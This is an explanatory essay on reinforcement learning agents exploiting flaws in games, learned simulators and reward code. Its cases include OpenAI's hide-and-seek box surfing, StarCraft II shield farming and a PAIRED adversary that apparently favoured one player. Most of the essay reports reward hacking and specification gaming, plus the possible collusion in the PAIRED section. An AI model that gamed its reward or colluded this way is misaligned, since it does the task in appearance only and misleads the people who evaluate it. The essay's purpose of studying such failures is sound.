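An agent can exploit the score code if it can change the number the code reads without achieving what that number is meant to measure. The NetHack task that accepted a hallucinated Oracle and the Minecraft reward for phantom items both had this fault. In a team game, two players who are each rewarded for picking up an item could pass it back and forth to collect the reward repeatedly. Capping the reward limits the damage. The published VPT reward gave the agent 1 for a crafting table only once per episode, so a second phantom table would have earned nothing. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes had no cap because the researchers wanted the agent to keep producing them.

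### Learned simulators

In a learned simulator, or world model, a neural network replaces the game's code. It learns from recordings of the real game to predict the result of each action, and the agent trains on these predictions. The transition function T̂ is then a statistical estimate instead of programmed rules, and it is least reliable in situations the recordings rarely cover. One advantage is that researchers can treat the real game as the intended one and compare the results of running the same policy there and in the simulator.

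The best-known case comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 work on the shooting game Doom, which Dharna and colleagues quote at length. One network compressed each frame of the game, another predicted what would come next, and a small controller chose the moves. The researchers trained the controller entirely inside the predicted game. In early experiments, it learned a trick that does not exist in the real Doom. In some rollouts, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from shooting a single fireball, and when a fireball began to form, it moved in a way that extinguished it.

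Ha and Schmidhuber attributed the exploit to the controller's access to the prediction network's internal memory, which is like a player seeing everything in the game engine's memory instead of only the screen. The controller could therefore look for movements that put the network into states that led to no fireballs. The example is slightly removed from reinforcement learning because they trained the controller with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly varies the most successful candidates.

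Researchers now train agents in much richer generated worlds. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that learned by reinforcement inside a video model trained largely on existing video and action data. The clearest evidence on exploitation comes from a smaller system. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) built a learned simulator of a battle game where two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The game has 206 units and lasts up to 6,000 ticks. The policy trained only in the simulator, in episodes of 1,400 ticks, whereas earlier methods typically simulate 15 to 20 steps at a time. It then played real matches against the game's built-in opponent.

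At first, training kept collapsing, even though Kieto was already retraining the simulator continuously on the policy's newest real games. The policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games from one side of the map, called radiant, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. Nothing Kieto measured inside the simulator tracked these collapses, and during one of them the correlation between simulated reward and real wins was only 0.23. In the real games, kills and deaths fell together with wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The simulator gave too many experience points for safe play and the reward penalised death, so avoiding fights appeared to increase reward. This policy received only the observations available to a player of the real game, so a policy can exploit a simulator without the access to its internal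 memory that Ha and Schmidhuber blamed in the Doom case.

The retraining made the simulator more accurate. The original version predicted about the right number of tower falls on the games it learned from, but 1.79 times the real number on games played by the final policy. For the continuously retrained version, the figure was 1.16. To measure the effect of retraining alone, Kieto trained policies from the same starting point in frozen copies of the old and new simulators, with two runs in each. Policies trained in the old simulator won 49.0 percent of real radiant games, and those trained in the new one won 58.2 percent, a difference of 9.2 points with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.5 to 14.7.

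Retraining alone did not stop the collapses, which ended when Kieto also penalised the policy for straying too far from the version that had done best in real games, and removed the penalty for dying. With these changes, the policy won 70.2 percent of 600 radiant games. That result is less impressive given that the game's own opponent won all 300 of its radiant games, and no policy won any games from the other side. The study is also a single-author preprint about one game, and the full training loop ran only once in each configuration. The collapse and the frozen-simulator comparison are still good evidence that a policy can improve in a generated world while getting worse at the real game.

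Some of the simulator's errors seem to have affected the final policy. Simulated heroes died too rarely, by a factor of 2.4, and in real games the policy lost 3.3 lives for every kill. Kieto calls this link an inference, and the policy already played much the same way before the continuous retraining began.

Flaws in a generated world are harder to fix permanently than bugs in ordinary code. A programmer can add a missing wall once, but a learned simulator may develop new errors whenever it retrains, and a policy that changes its behaviour enters situations that the old recordings did not cover. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in these situations. World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training method the paper describes, therefore feeds the updated policy's behaviour back into the simulator, much as Kieto did. *Imagined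 Autocurricula* (2025) closed a simpler loophole by randomly varying the length of simulated episodes so that the agent could not exploit a fixed ending.

### How networked games keep machines in step

In an online game, each player's computer runs its own copy of the program, called the client. Messages between machines arrive after a delay, called latency, so the copies are never in exactly the same state, and designers have to decide which machine's version the game treats as correct.

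Many games use an authoritative server, a machine whose version of events counts as true. The players' machines, called clients, send inputs to the server, which computes the game and sends back the results. If a client reports an impossible position, the server can reject it. In a peer-to-peer game, the players' machines communicate directly. One of them may act as the server, which gives its owner almost no latency, or all of them may compute the game in parallel.

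When players' machines compute a game in parallel, they often run in lockstep. Each machine sends only its player's inputs and computes each step once it has everyone's inputs for it. This saves bandwidth, especially in strategy games with hundreds of units, but every machine must compute exactly the same result from the same inputs. A small difference in rounding or in the order of random numbers can grow until the players are in effect playing different games, which is called desynchronisation. Programs can detect it by comparing checksums of the game state, and they often end the match when the checksums differ. A player could benefit if the match then counted as a draw, or if each machine recorded its own winner.

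*Intelligent Middle-Level Game Control* (2018) describes a looser arrangement, a two-player prototype in which the server and the client run their own simulations in parallel to double the available computing power. Each machine then sends its player's next action to the other for a final simulation.

With an authoritative server, controls would feel slow if the client waited for the server's reply before showing each action. Clients therefore use prediction, showing the player's own action immediately and correcting it later if the server's result differs. mojira.dev's *Client-server desync on seemingly invalid block placement*, a Minecraft bug report, describes a case where this correction doesn't happen. When a player places a block, the client removes it from the displayed inventory to hide the lag. If the server rejects the placement, the block stays missing from the display until something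 updates that slot, although it is still in the server's copy of the inventory. The fault appears even in single-player games, which have also contained a client and a server since version 1.3.1. An agent can earn reward from a display error like this only if the reward code reads the client's copy.

### A hit that two machines judge differently

Suppose Ana shoots at Ben in a game with an authoritative server. A message takes 60 milliseconds to travel between Ana's machine and the server, and 40 milliseconds between Ben's and the server. Ben is running for cover at 5 metres per second. All times below are in milliseconds on a single perfect clock that starts when Ben reaches cover on his own screen.

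| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ben reaches cover on his own screen. |
| 40 | His message arrives, and the server records him in cover. |
| 90 | Ana's screen shows the server's state from time 30, with Ben still in the open. She aims at him and fires. |
| 100 | Ben reaches cover on Ana's screen. |
| 150 | Ana's shot arrives at the server. |
| 190 | The server's verdict arrives at Ben's machine. |

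If the server checks the shot against its current state, Ana misses, because at time 150 the server has had Ben in cover for 110 milliseconds. Ana will feel cheated, since her aim was correct on her screen. Many shooting games therefore use lag compensation, in which the server goes back to the state that the shooter saw. Here it goes back 120 milliseconds, to time 30, when Ben was in the open, so the shot hits. Ben will then feel cheated, because on his screen he has been in cover for 190 milliseconds and has run almost a metre past the corner.

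Designers who choose lag compensation accept that some players will die behind cover even when every machine is working correctly. Lag compensation becomes a flaw if players can gain by slowing their own connections, because a longer delay makes the server rewind further. Servers can limit this by capping how far they rewind. An agent could learn this strategy only if its actions affected the delay and its reward depended on whether the server counted a hit.

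### Rollback and duplicated items

Fighting games often use rollback. Each machine predicts the other player's next input, usually by assuming that the player will keep doing the same thing, and continues without waiting for the real input. If the real input differs, the machine returns to the last confirmed state and recomputes the steps since then. At 60 steps per second and a latency of 50 milliseconds, it recomputes about three steps. The technique fails if the program does not restore everything, for example if a point from the abandoned version stays on the scoreboard. A player could exploit this by changing inputs at moments when a wrong prediction awards a point.

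Duplicated items often come from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two operations finish. Suppose two processes handle a chest containing one sword. Each checks the chest, finds the sword and gives it to a different player before either records that the sword is gone, so the game now contains two swords. Programmers prevent this by combining the check and the removal into one operation that nothing can interrupt.

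Some extra items on the screen are display errors rather than duplicates. A report on the bug tracker of Mojang, the company that develops Minecraft, says that when a player edits a chest while a hopper, a device that moves items automatically, is filling it, ghost items can appear or real ones can seem to vanish. The display corrects itself when the player clicks on them. Ghost items exist only on the client, so they are worthless to an agent unless the reward code counts them. A true duplicate is valuable wherever the reward depends on items or wealth, because it exists in the server's records.

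### Flaws must be present in training

Whether an agent learns to exploit a flaw usually depends on whether the flaw is present in the training loop. The agent's actions must be able to trigger the flaw during training, and the reward must reflect the result. If the training version of the game lacks the flaw, the agent cannot trigger it, no matter how many episodes it trains for.

Agents probably can't learn to exploit most network flaws, because training needs far more play than an online service could provide. The VPT researchers collected about 1.4 million ten-minute Minecraft episodes in six days, roughly 1,600 hours of play for every hour of training. Ordinary Minecraft has a server that runs at 20 steps per second and a client that typically draws 60 to 100 frames per second. The researchers ran both in a single thread at the same rate, which let them run the game faster or slower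 than real time and avoided faults such as missing pieces of the world. Agents that train in RocketSim likewise play Rocket League matches on one machine, with no remote server and therefore no lag compensation.

Training software also tends to remove the delay caused by the agent itself. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* explains that researchers can pause the game while the agent chooses an action. In real-time play the game continues, so the action may no longer suit the situation once the agent has chosen it. The same work mentions that people have exploited delays in financial trading for profit. They could learn to do this because the delays affected their actual earnings.

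A network flaw could still enter training in several ways. Developers may add artificial latency to prepare an agent for online play, or let it continue learning on live servers. A local version of the game may also keep the client and server separate, as Minecraft does. Developers may also choose among finished policies by their results online. Kieto's real games similarly helped determine which version of the policy to keep, although the policy never trained in them directly. A studio that kept whichever version won most often on its servers could select one that happened to benefit from lag, even if no version had learned to do so from reward.

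A policy can also trigger a network flaw by accident after training, for example by sending inputs faster than the server's programmers expected. If it has stopped learning, it will not get better at triggering the flaw, even if it often wins as a result.

There is no known documented case of an agent learning from reward to exploit latency, lag compensation, rollback or a race condition between machines. None of the environment exploits that Dharna and colleagues list involves a network between players. An example could exist in an obscure paper or a studio's internal records. Few researchers train agents over real networks, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about what agents would learn there. Nothing indicates that the overpowered computer-controlled ships in Elite Dangerous, which are sometimes cited as an example, learned from reward.

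The closest candidate is phantom crafting in Minecraft. Mojang's *In the survival inventory, when putting something into the crafting field*, a confirmed bug report, describes ghost items that appear when a player fills the crafting grid and closes the inventory within the same frame. Mojang's *You can duplicate items and create "ghost" items* attributes similar items to the recipe book, which the VPT agent used, but that report is unconfirmed, and Mojang closed it as a duplicate. These similarities suggest the agent may have learned to exploit a mismatch between Minecraft's client and server, even though both ran on one machine.

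However, no source makes this connection, and one detail doesn't fit exactly. The VPT agent could not press the inventory key in the same step as any other button or mouse movement, so it could not have filled the grid and closed the inventory in one step. If the phantom items did come from such a disagreement, the agent must have closed the inventory a step later, while the program was still waiting to fill the grid.

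## The hide-and-seek experiment

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable objects. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the researchers, nearly all of them at OpenAI, wanted to see how competition would drive the agents to find and use tools. The agents did learn to use tools, but they also found at least four flaws in the game, which the researchers had not been looking for.

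### Rules and training

Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, and three to nine boxes, at least three of which are elongated. The rooms and walls change from episode to episode, and no agent can move them. An agent is a sphere that can push itself horizontally, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees only the objects and other agents that are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, but its 30 range sensors measure distances all around it.

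An episode lasts 240 timesteps. The first 40 percent, or 96 timesteps, is a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and no agent earns reward. On every later timestep, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if the seekers can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite. If all the hiders stay out of sight throughout, each earns 144. Touching a box or a ramp earns nothing by itself. The only other reward is −10 for going too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square.

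The agents trained by self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. All of them used the same network, but each acted on its own observations. During training, a second network predicted future reward from the full state of the game, including objects the agents could not see. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward 96 timesteps away kept about 83 percent of its value, which gave the hiders good reason to use the preparation phase.

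### Six stages of play

The agents' strategies developed in six stages. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum because each team's new strategy creates a new problem for the other team.

| Stage | New behaviour | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them. | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls to make a shelter. | About 25 million |
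| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in. | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build. | No figure given |

The seekers took about 75 million episodes to learn to counter the shelters, while the hiders took only about 10 million to learn to counter the ramps. One likely reason is that a seeker has to grab a ramp, drag it to the right place, climb it and jump before earning any reward. The hiders already knew how to move and lock objects, and only had to do the same with ramps. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues report that the default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion timesteps, and 34 hours to reach ramp defence.

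The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Bowen Baker told Inverse that box surfing was probably what surprised the team most. It appeared only after about 270 million more episodes, so if the team had stopped at ramp defence, they would have had no sign that surfing was possible.

### How box surfing worked

In the hide-and-seek game, the movement action applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not it was touching the ground, and grabbing an object bound it to the agent. A seeker that stood on a box and grabbed it could therefore move itself and the box together. A person standing on a real crate can't do this with a steady push, because they have only the crate to push against. Both rules seem harmless for an agent on the floor, which needs to walk and drag things.

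To get onto a box, the seeker dragged it next to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, surfed to the edge of the shelter and jumped in. The hiders had locked the ramp as a defence, but locking a ramp stops seekers only from moving it, not from climbing it.

The hiders responded by locking every box during the preparation phase, so that the seekers had nothing to ride. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes, respectively, than a single hider did. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence, which Baker and colleagues think is because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Competition between the agents therefore only partly countered the exploit. The researchers list surfing among the game's unwanted behaviours, but they did not change the movement rule, and they counted surfing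 and the defence against it as two of the six stages.

### Running away and misusing ramps

The other three exploits are not among the six stages. In the first, hiders used their head start to run away, carrying something to block the seekers' view. Dharna and colleagues say that early versions of the game had no boundary and that the hiders carried a wall. Baker and colleagues say the hiders carried boxes, and Packt Hub, which reproduces OpenAI's captions for its videos of the exploits, also describes a box. Baker and colleagues are more likely to be right, since agents in the published game cannot move walls. An elongated box looks much like a wall, which may explain the confusion.

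The accounts also differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win, whereas OpenAI writes in its caption that they learned to run endlessly "in rare cases". Both could be true if hiders learned the trick in few training runs but it always worked in those runs. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers stopped it by adding walls around the play area and a penalty for leaving it. OpenAI mentions only the penalty in its caption. If the −10 penalty applies at every timestep outside, hiders never gain by leaving, because a hider inside receives at worst −1 per timestep.

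In the second exploit, hiders removed the ramps from the play area, leaving the seekers without any. They pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and the physics engine let it through the wall. The penalty for leaving the play area did not prevent this because it applied only to agents. In a simpler version of the game, the quadrant environment, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking an object outside. They do not describe adding this penalty to the main game.

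Seekers need a ramp to get onto a box, so they could hardly have learned box surfing if the hiders had regularly pushed both ramps out of the play area. In the main training runs, the hiders probably locked the ramps inside the area far more often than they pushed them out.

The seekers found the third exploit. In a September 2019 post that The Sociable reproduces, OpenAI wrote that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The agents have no action that pushes them upward, so the lift must have come from the collision, probably as the physics engine forced the agent, ramp and wall apart. Baker and colleagues don't describe a fix for this exploit either.

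### Which exploits had a counter

The seekers' two exploits had counters inside the game. Hiders could stop surfing by locking the boxes, and they could probably stop launching by locking the ramps, as they already did, since a seeker cannot run at a wall with a locked ramp. The hiders' two exploits seem to have had no counter. If all agents move at about the same speed, a seeker cannot make up a 96-timestep head start in an endless world. Seekers also can't protect a ramp while they are unable to move, and once the ramp is outside, the walls and the penalty keep them from fetching it.

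The difference comes from the order of play. The hiders act first, so they can prepare for anything the seekers have learned to do later in the episode. The seekers cannot interfere during the preparation phase. If the hiders do something irreversible then, more training will not teach the seekers to counter it, and only the developers can correct the imbalance.

A variant of the game shows the same problem. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food around the middle of a walled area and rewarded two seekers for collecting it, while three hiders lost reward for each piece collected. For the first 100 of 200 timesteps, the game disabled the seekers' controls so that the hiders could prepare, but the hiders could still push them. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with elongated boxes, instead of building a large fort around the food as the researchers had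 expected.

The researchers then varied a penalty for hiders who went near the walls, and the hiders trapped the seekers in every version. Without the penalty, the hiders learned to trap them in half the training time. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, learning took twice as long, and the hiders kept away from the walls by pushing the seekers with a long box. It is debatable whether trapping the seekers counts as an exploit. Children playing hide-and-seek would call it cheating, but Baker and colleagues were pleased with it as a sign that competition produces complex behaviour, and they did not say they wanted to prevent it.

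### What the agents needed to get that far

The amount of experience used in each update made a large difference. By default, each update step used a batch of 64,000 chunks of ten timesteps, or 640,000 timesteps. With batches half that size, the agents needed more hours but only slightly more episodes to reach ramp defence. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000 chunks, they never reached it within the episodes OpenAI had allotted. A plausible explanation is that successes with a new tool are rare at first, and in a small batch, chance variation in the other episodes obscures their effect. The researchers did not test this, and agents trained with small batches might have reached ramp defence in a longer run.

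The agents also learned less when the researchers restricted the second network's view from the whole game to what the agents could see. With the same computing budget, they never got past using ramps.

Agents also reached more stages when the game varied more. Baker and colleagues saw all six stages with one agent per team and with seven boxes of fixed shape, as long as the walls and starting positions varied. When they removed the walls, teams of one to three agents reached only four stages, and single hiders reached only two, running around with boxes as movable shields. The movement rule that permits surfing was presumably the same in all these versions, but a developer who tested the physics only in the simplest one would have missed the flaw.

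Baker and colleagues also compared competition with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring. In their main comparison, an agent received 0.1/√N for reaching a state, where N is the number of times it had visited that state, including the current visit. The first visit earned 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01. When the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents moved the boxes a lot but with no apparent purpose. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents observed, they moved the boxes much less. A second method, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a network predicts badly, did only slightly better on the full observations.

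Hide-and-seek agents built shelters even though nobody had told the algorithm that box positions were important. The comparison with exploring agents is less informative about exploits, because the researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved, not whether the agents used flaws. An exploring agent might ride on a box once because it had not done so before, but without opponents it would have no reason to ride the box to a shelter. Rewards for exploration can lead to loopholes too, as with the NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal.

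### Unmeasured exploits

The hide-and-seek experiment provides good evidence of how these exploits worked and of the order in which surfing and its counter appeared, but almost none of how often the agents used them. The researchers noticed the exploits by watching the agents play. They also recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, but surfing showed up in these figures only as a slight increase in box movement, which ordinary dragging could also have caused. Surfing did not show up in the reward either. Baker and colleagues warn that a team can discover a new skill without any matching change in its reward.

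The paper also reports no test of the same policies with the movement rule corrected, so it is unknown how much of the seekers' return depended on surfing. Surfing was not an accident of a single run, since the main results average three independent runs and all six stages also appeared in several modified versions of the game. But all of these results come from one environment built by one team.

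### Replications and variants

Several other groups have trained agents in the same game, and their agents went through the same first four stages. *SRL* (2023) describes a system for spreading reinforcement learning over more than ten thousand processor cores. The paper reports a rerun of the full game and lists four stages, ending when the hiders lock the ramps. Surfing took OpenAI's agents more than twice as many episodes as ramp defence, so it is unclear whether the agents in the rerun would have learned to surf with more training.

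The quadrant environment is a smaller test with one room in a corner and one or two boxes, which hiders use to block the doorways. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) gives the hiders' average reward in each stage of a version with two hiders and one seeker. It was about −20 when they could only run, 30 once they barricaded themselves, 25 after the seeker learned to use the ramp, and 40 after they learned to keep the ramp away from the seeker. *AutoDIME* (2022) reports the same four stages and detects the last two automatically from how far the ramp moves. The ramp moves further during an episode when seekers start using it, and further during the preparation phase when hiders start defending against this. Neither study covers surfing much, because the seekers have no boxes to ride once the hiders lock them in the doorways.

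Agents that did not learn from reward have reached some of the same strategies much faster. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model that writes short programs to move and keeps notes for later rounds. With five games per round, the hider built shelters by round 4 and the seeker used ramps by round 10. The researchers caution against comparing these numbers directly with OpenAI's, because their model already knew about tools and space, while OpenAI's agents started from random networks. The behaviours they highlight are all ordinary uses of panels and ramps.

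Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) describe their own version of the game, with flying agents, in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They left out ramps, since a flying seeker doesn't need one, and gave the hiders objects to block doors and windows. They also made the game harder in four steps and directly rewarded shelter building by giving hiders a reward for closing each opening. They claim that their hiders learned to build shelters in 2.3 million steps, against 25 million in OpenAI's experiment. But OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 timesteps each, or about six billion timesteps in total, and the two games are too different for a meaningful comparison.

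Kamal and colleagues' agents found two glitches that OpenAI had not reported. Seekers passed through walls at high speed, and hiders wedged themselves into corners of the play area to avoid a large penalty for colliding with seekers. In their conclusion, Kamal and colleagues mention both glitches and recommend designing environments that prevent them, but they do not say how often either occurred.

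## First-hand accounts from researchers

OpenAI published its hide-and-seek exploits along with the rest of the experiment, which is unusual. Researchers who find an exploit tend to fix the fault, rerun the experiment and write up the version that worked, so the exploit is passed on only as a story they tell colleagues. Two groups have collected such stories, and several of the best-known cases of programs exploiting competitive games come from these collections.

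### Two collections of anecdotes

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about evolutionary search. Lehman and colleagues wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. Lehman and colleagues call the collection fact-checked, but the checking seems to have consisted mainly of getting each story from the scientists involved.

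*AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, is a sequel with some of the same organisers and covers the rest of machine learning. The organisers posted a call on social media and approached researchers they thought had a suitable story, sometimes after hearing it over drinks at a conference. Contributors sent a summary and gave more detail on request, and the organisers promised them a chance to read the paper before final publication. A supplement gives the source of each of the 26 anecdotes, and block quotations separate the contributors' own words from the organisers' retelling.

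Both collections cover much more than games, and many of the surprises in them are not exploits. Only four of the 26 newer cases describe reinforcement learning agents exploiting an environment in which several agents were learning. One comes from hide-and-seek, two from StarCraft II, and one from the training method PAIRED.

### Shield farming in StarCraft II

In 2019, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues released the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in StarCraft II. Each agent commands one unit and has to cooperate with its teammates. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight version of the benchmark, the game's built-in AI commands the enemy.

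An untrained team rarely wins, so the designers added shaped reward for damaging enemy units. Units of one race, the Protoss, have a shield that an attacker must deplete before it can reduce their hit points, and the shield recovers if the unit isn't damaged for a while. The reward counted damage to both shields and hit points. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let their shields recover, and damage them again, in a cycle.

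*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives SMAC's reward as one point for each point of damage, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. A zealot, a Protoss foot soldier, has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). Suppose the agents have just removed a zealot's shield. They can kill it for 100 + 10 = 110 points, or they can back off, let the shield recover and earn another 50 points each time they remove it.

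The number of times the shield recovers depends on the time left, so suppose it recovers eight times. Farming the shield then earns 8 × 50 = 400, compared with 110 for the kill. If this zealot is the last enemy alive, killing it also wins the battle and earns 310 in total, still less than 400. Ignoring discounting, the best policy would farm the shield eight times and kill the zealot just before time ran out, earning 710. But a team that waits slightly too long loses the battle.

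The designers could have removed the incentive by subtracting a point for every shield point an enemy recovered. Each cycle would then add 50 points and subtract 50, cancelling out as in the form of shaped reward that Andrew Ng and colleagues proposed. The designers could also have noticed the problem from the scores. *SMAClite* explains that SMAC scales its reward so that a battle should earn at most 20. A team that earns more than 20 must have received credit for some of the same health or shield points more than once.

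Samvelyan's account contains no measurements, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) reports some for what appears to be the same behaviour. The paper tested a new algorithm called MA-Trace on 14 SMAC battles. In 13 of them, its median win rate over ten training runs was between 78 and 100 percent. In the remaining battle, where three Protoss units called stalkers face five zealots, both the median and the upper quartile were 0 percent. Three rival algorithms won that battle between 98 and 100 percent of the time. Zawalski and colleagues explain that their agents earned more reward by keeping the zealots alive than by killing them. The extra reward almost certainly came from the zealots' shields, since their hit points do not recover.

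A fourth rival, COMA, also had a win rate of 0 percent in this battle, but it won nothing in six of the other battles either, so it was probably simply fighting badly. Researchers cannot tell from win rates alone whether an agent fights badly or has found a way to earn more reward without winning, so they need to look at the reward as well.

Dharna and colleagues write that the SMAC researchers patched the shield exploit, but the measurements suggest that agents trained with MA-Trace found it two years after the benchmark's release. The patch may have come later, or it may not have covered every battle.

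*JaxMARL* (2023) describes a faster imitation of SMAC that removes the exploit for an unrelated reason. The paper says the imitation omits shields because a shield recharges only after ten seconds out of combat, which is unlikely during a short skirmish. That assumption is reasonable for players who are trying to win, but agents that earn reward from recharged shields have a reason to stop fighting for ten seconds.

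### Handing the battle to the built-in AI

The second StarCraft II story comes from Jakob Foerster, who worked on the same benchmark. In an early experiment, the researchers trained agents without shaped reward. The reward rose, and they assumed the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents had learned to run outside the area where the wrapper let them give orders. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took over the units and did the fighting.

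Without shaped reward, the agents presumably earned something only by winning, so the rising reward means the built-in AI was winning battles the agents would have lost. Foerster gives no win rate, but the same kind of AI controlled the enemy, so when the agents left the area, the battle became a match between two similar programs. With equal armies and settings, each side would win about half the time, far more often than an untrained team would.

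Leaving the area was also much easier to learn than fighting. Agents only had to keep moving in one direction to hand over control, whereas winning by fighting required several of them to choose suitable targets, move at the right moments and coordinate with one another. A learning algorithm that starts with random actions is therefore likely to find the boundary long before it finds good tactics.

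In the shield case, the agents played StarCraft II as its makers had designed it. The problem came from the shaped reward, and removing that reward fixes it. But the agents that left the battlefield had no shaped reward, and the researchers did want them to win. A reward that measures the right thing prevents score exploits, but it doesn't fix a gap in the wrapper.

### The five-in-a-row tournament

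The oldest of these stories comes from a class Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. According to Lehman and colleagues, the final project was a tournament in five-in-a-row, a larger form of noughts and crosses, on a board with no edges. Most students submitted programs that searched ahead through possible moves. One submitted a neural network produced by evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning.

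The network had to choose a square on an infinite board, so its designer gave it output units with an exponential function, which can turn modest inputs into very large numbers. With the ordinary exponential, for example, raising the input from 5 to 20 raises the output from about 148 to about 485 million. The network could therefore choose a square very far from the other pieces as easily as one next to them.

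Networks that opened with a distant move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged the board in memory to include each new piece, so a distant move made them run out of memory and crash, which forfeited the game. For instance, a program that used one byte per square would need about 10 gigabytes if the new piece was 100,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically.

The opponents crashed because their code was faulty, and they lost under the tournament's rule about forfeits. This differs from an ordinary weakness in a player, such as Nexto's poor kickoffs, because a program that crashes has not been outplayed at five-in-a-row. The organisers could have prevented the win by limiting the size of the board.

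Lehman and colleagues give no details of the training, so it is unclear what the networks played against while they were evolving. If their opponents included programs that could crash, selection favoured the distant move because it won games. If not, the move was an accident of how the network encoded squares, and its effect in the tournament was luck. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution discovered the trick, which suggests the first explanation.

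### PAIRED

PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an agent by creating suitable levels for it. One agent, the adversary, designs the levels. Two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The researchers want the protagonist to become good at many kinds of level, and the antagonist serves as a standard of comparison. The adversary's reward is

J(antagonist) − J(protagonist)

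where J is the total reward a player earned on the level. The antagonist trains to increase this difference and the protagonist to reduce it. An impossible level earns the adversary nothing, because both players fail. A trivial one earns nothing either, because both succeed. The adversary does best with levels that are possible but still too hard for the protagonist.

Dennis and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot. The adversary disturbed the robot during each attempt by changing the resistance of a joint, rather than designing a level in advance. Training failed, and Dharna and colleagues report that the adversary seemed to distinguish between the two players. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist.

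As a made-up example, suppose the antagonist scores 80 and the protagonist 70 under the same disturbances. The adversary earns the difference, 10. If it can instead help the antagonist score 95 and hold the protagonist to 5, it earns 90. The protagonist then learns little because it faces impossible conditions, and the antagonist's score no longer shows what a good player could have achieved.

The researchers never established how the adversary told the players apart. One possibility is that the two had begun to move differently, so that the robot's current position revealed which of them was in control. Dharna and colleagues add that the antagonist might have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognise. They title the story "PAIRED Agents Learned to Collude", but only this second possibility would be collusion in the usual sense, since in the first the adversary treats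 the two players differently just because it gains by doing so.

The researchers could have narrowed this down simply by recording the disturbances from one player's attempt and replaying them for the other. Both players would then have faced the same conditions, and any remaining difference in score would have reflected skill. There is no report that anyone tried this.

### What anecdotes are worth

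A single reliable account is enough to prove that something can happen, however rare it is. The StarCraft II experiments showed that agents in a battle do not always take part in it, though a designer might have assumed beforehand that they would.

Many accounts also identify a cause, though with varying support. In one of the newer anecdotes, Peter Whidden rewarded an agent in the single-player game Pokémon Red for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly different images. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ before it counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The success of this fix is good evidence that he had found the cause, but no similar test supports the explanation in the PAIRED account.

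Neither group counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened, so the thirty-two stories don't show how common surprises are. Both groups asked for surprises, and Dharna and colleagues especially wanted cases that might look unsafe. Lehman and colleagues then picked about a third of their submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues still conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, which may be true but can't be established from stories collected this way. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their experiments surprise them. That would give a better estimate, although it would still rely on what people remember and choose to report.

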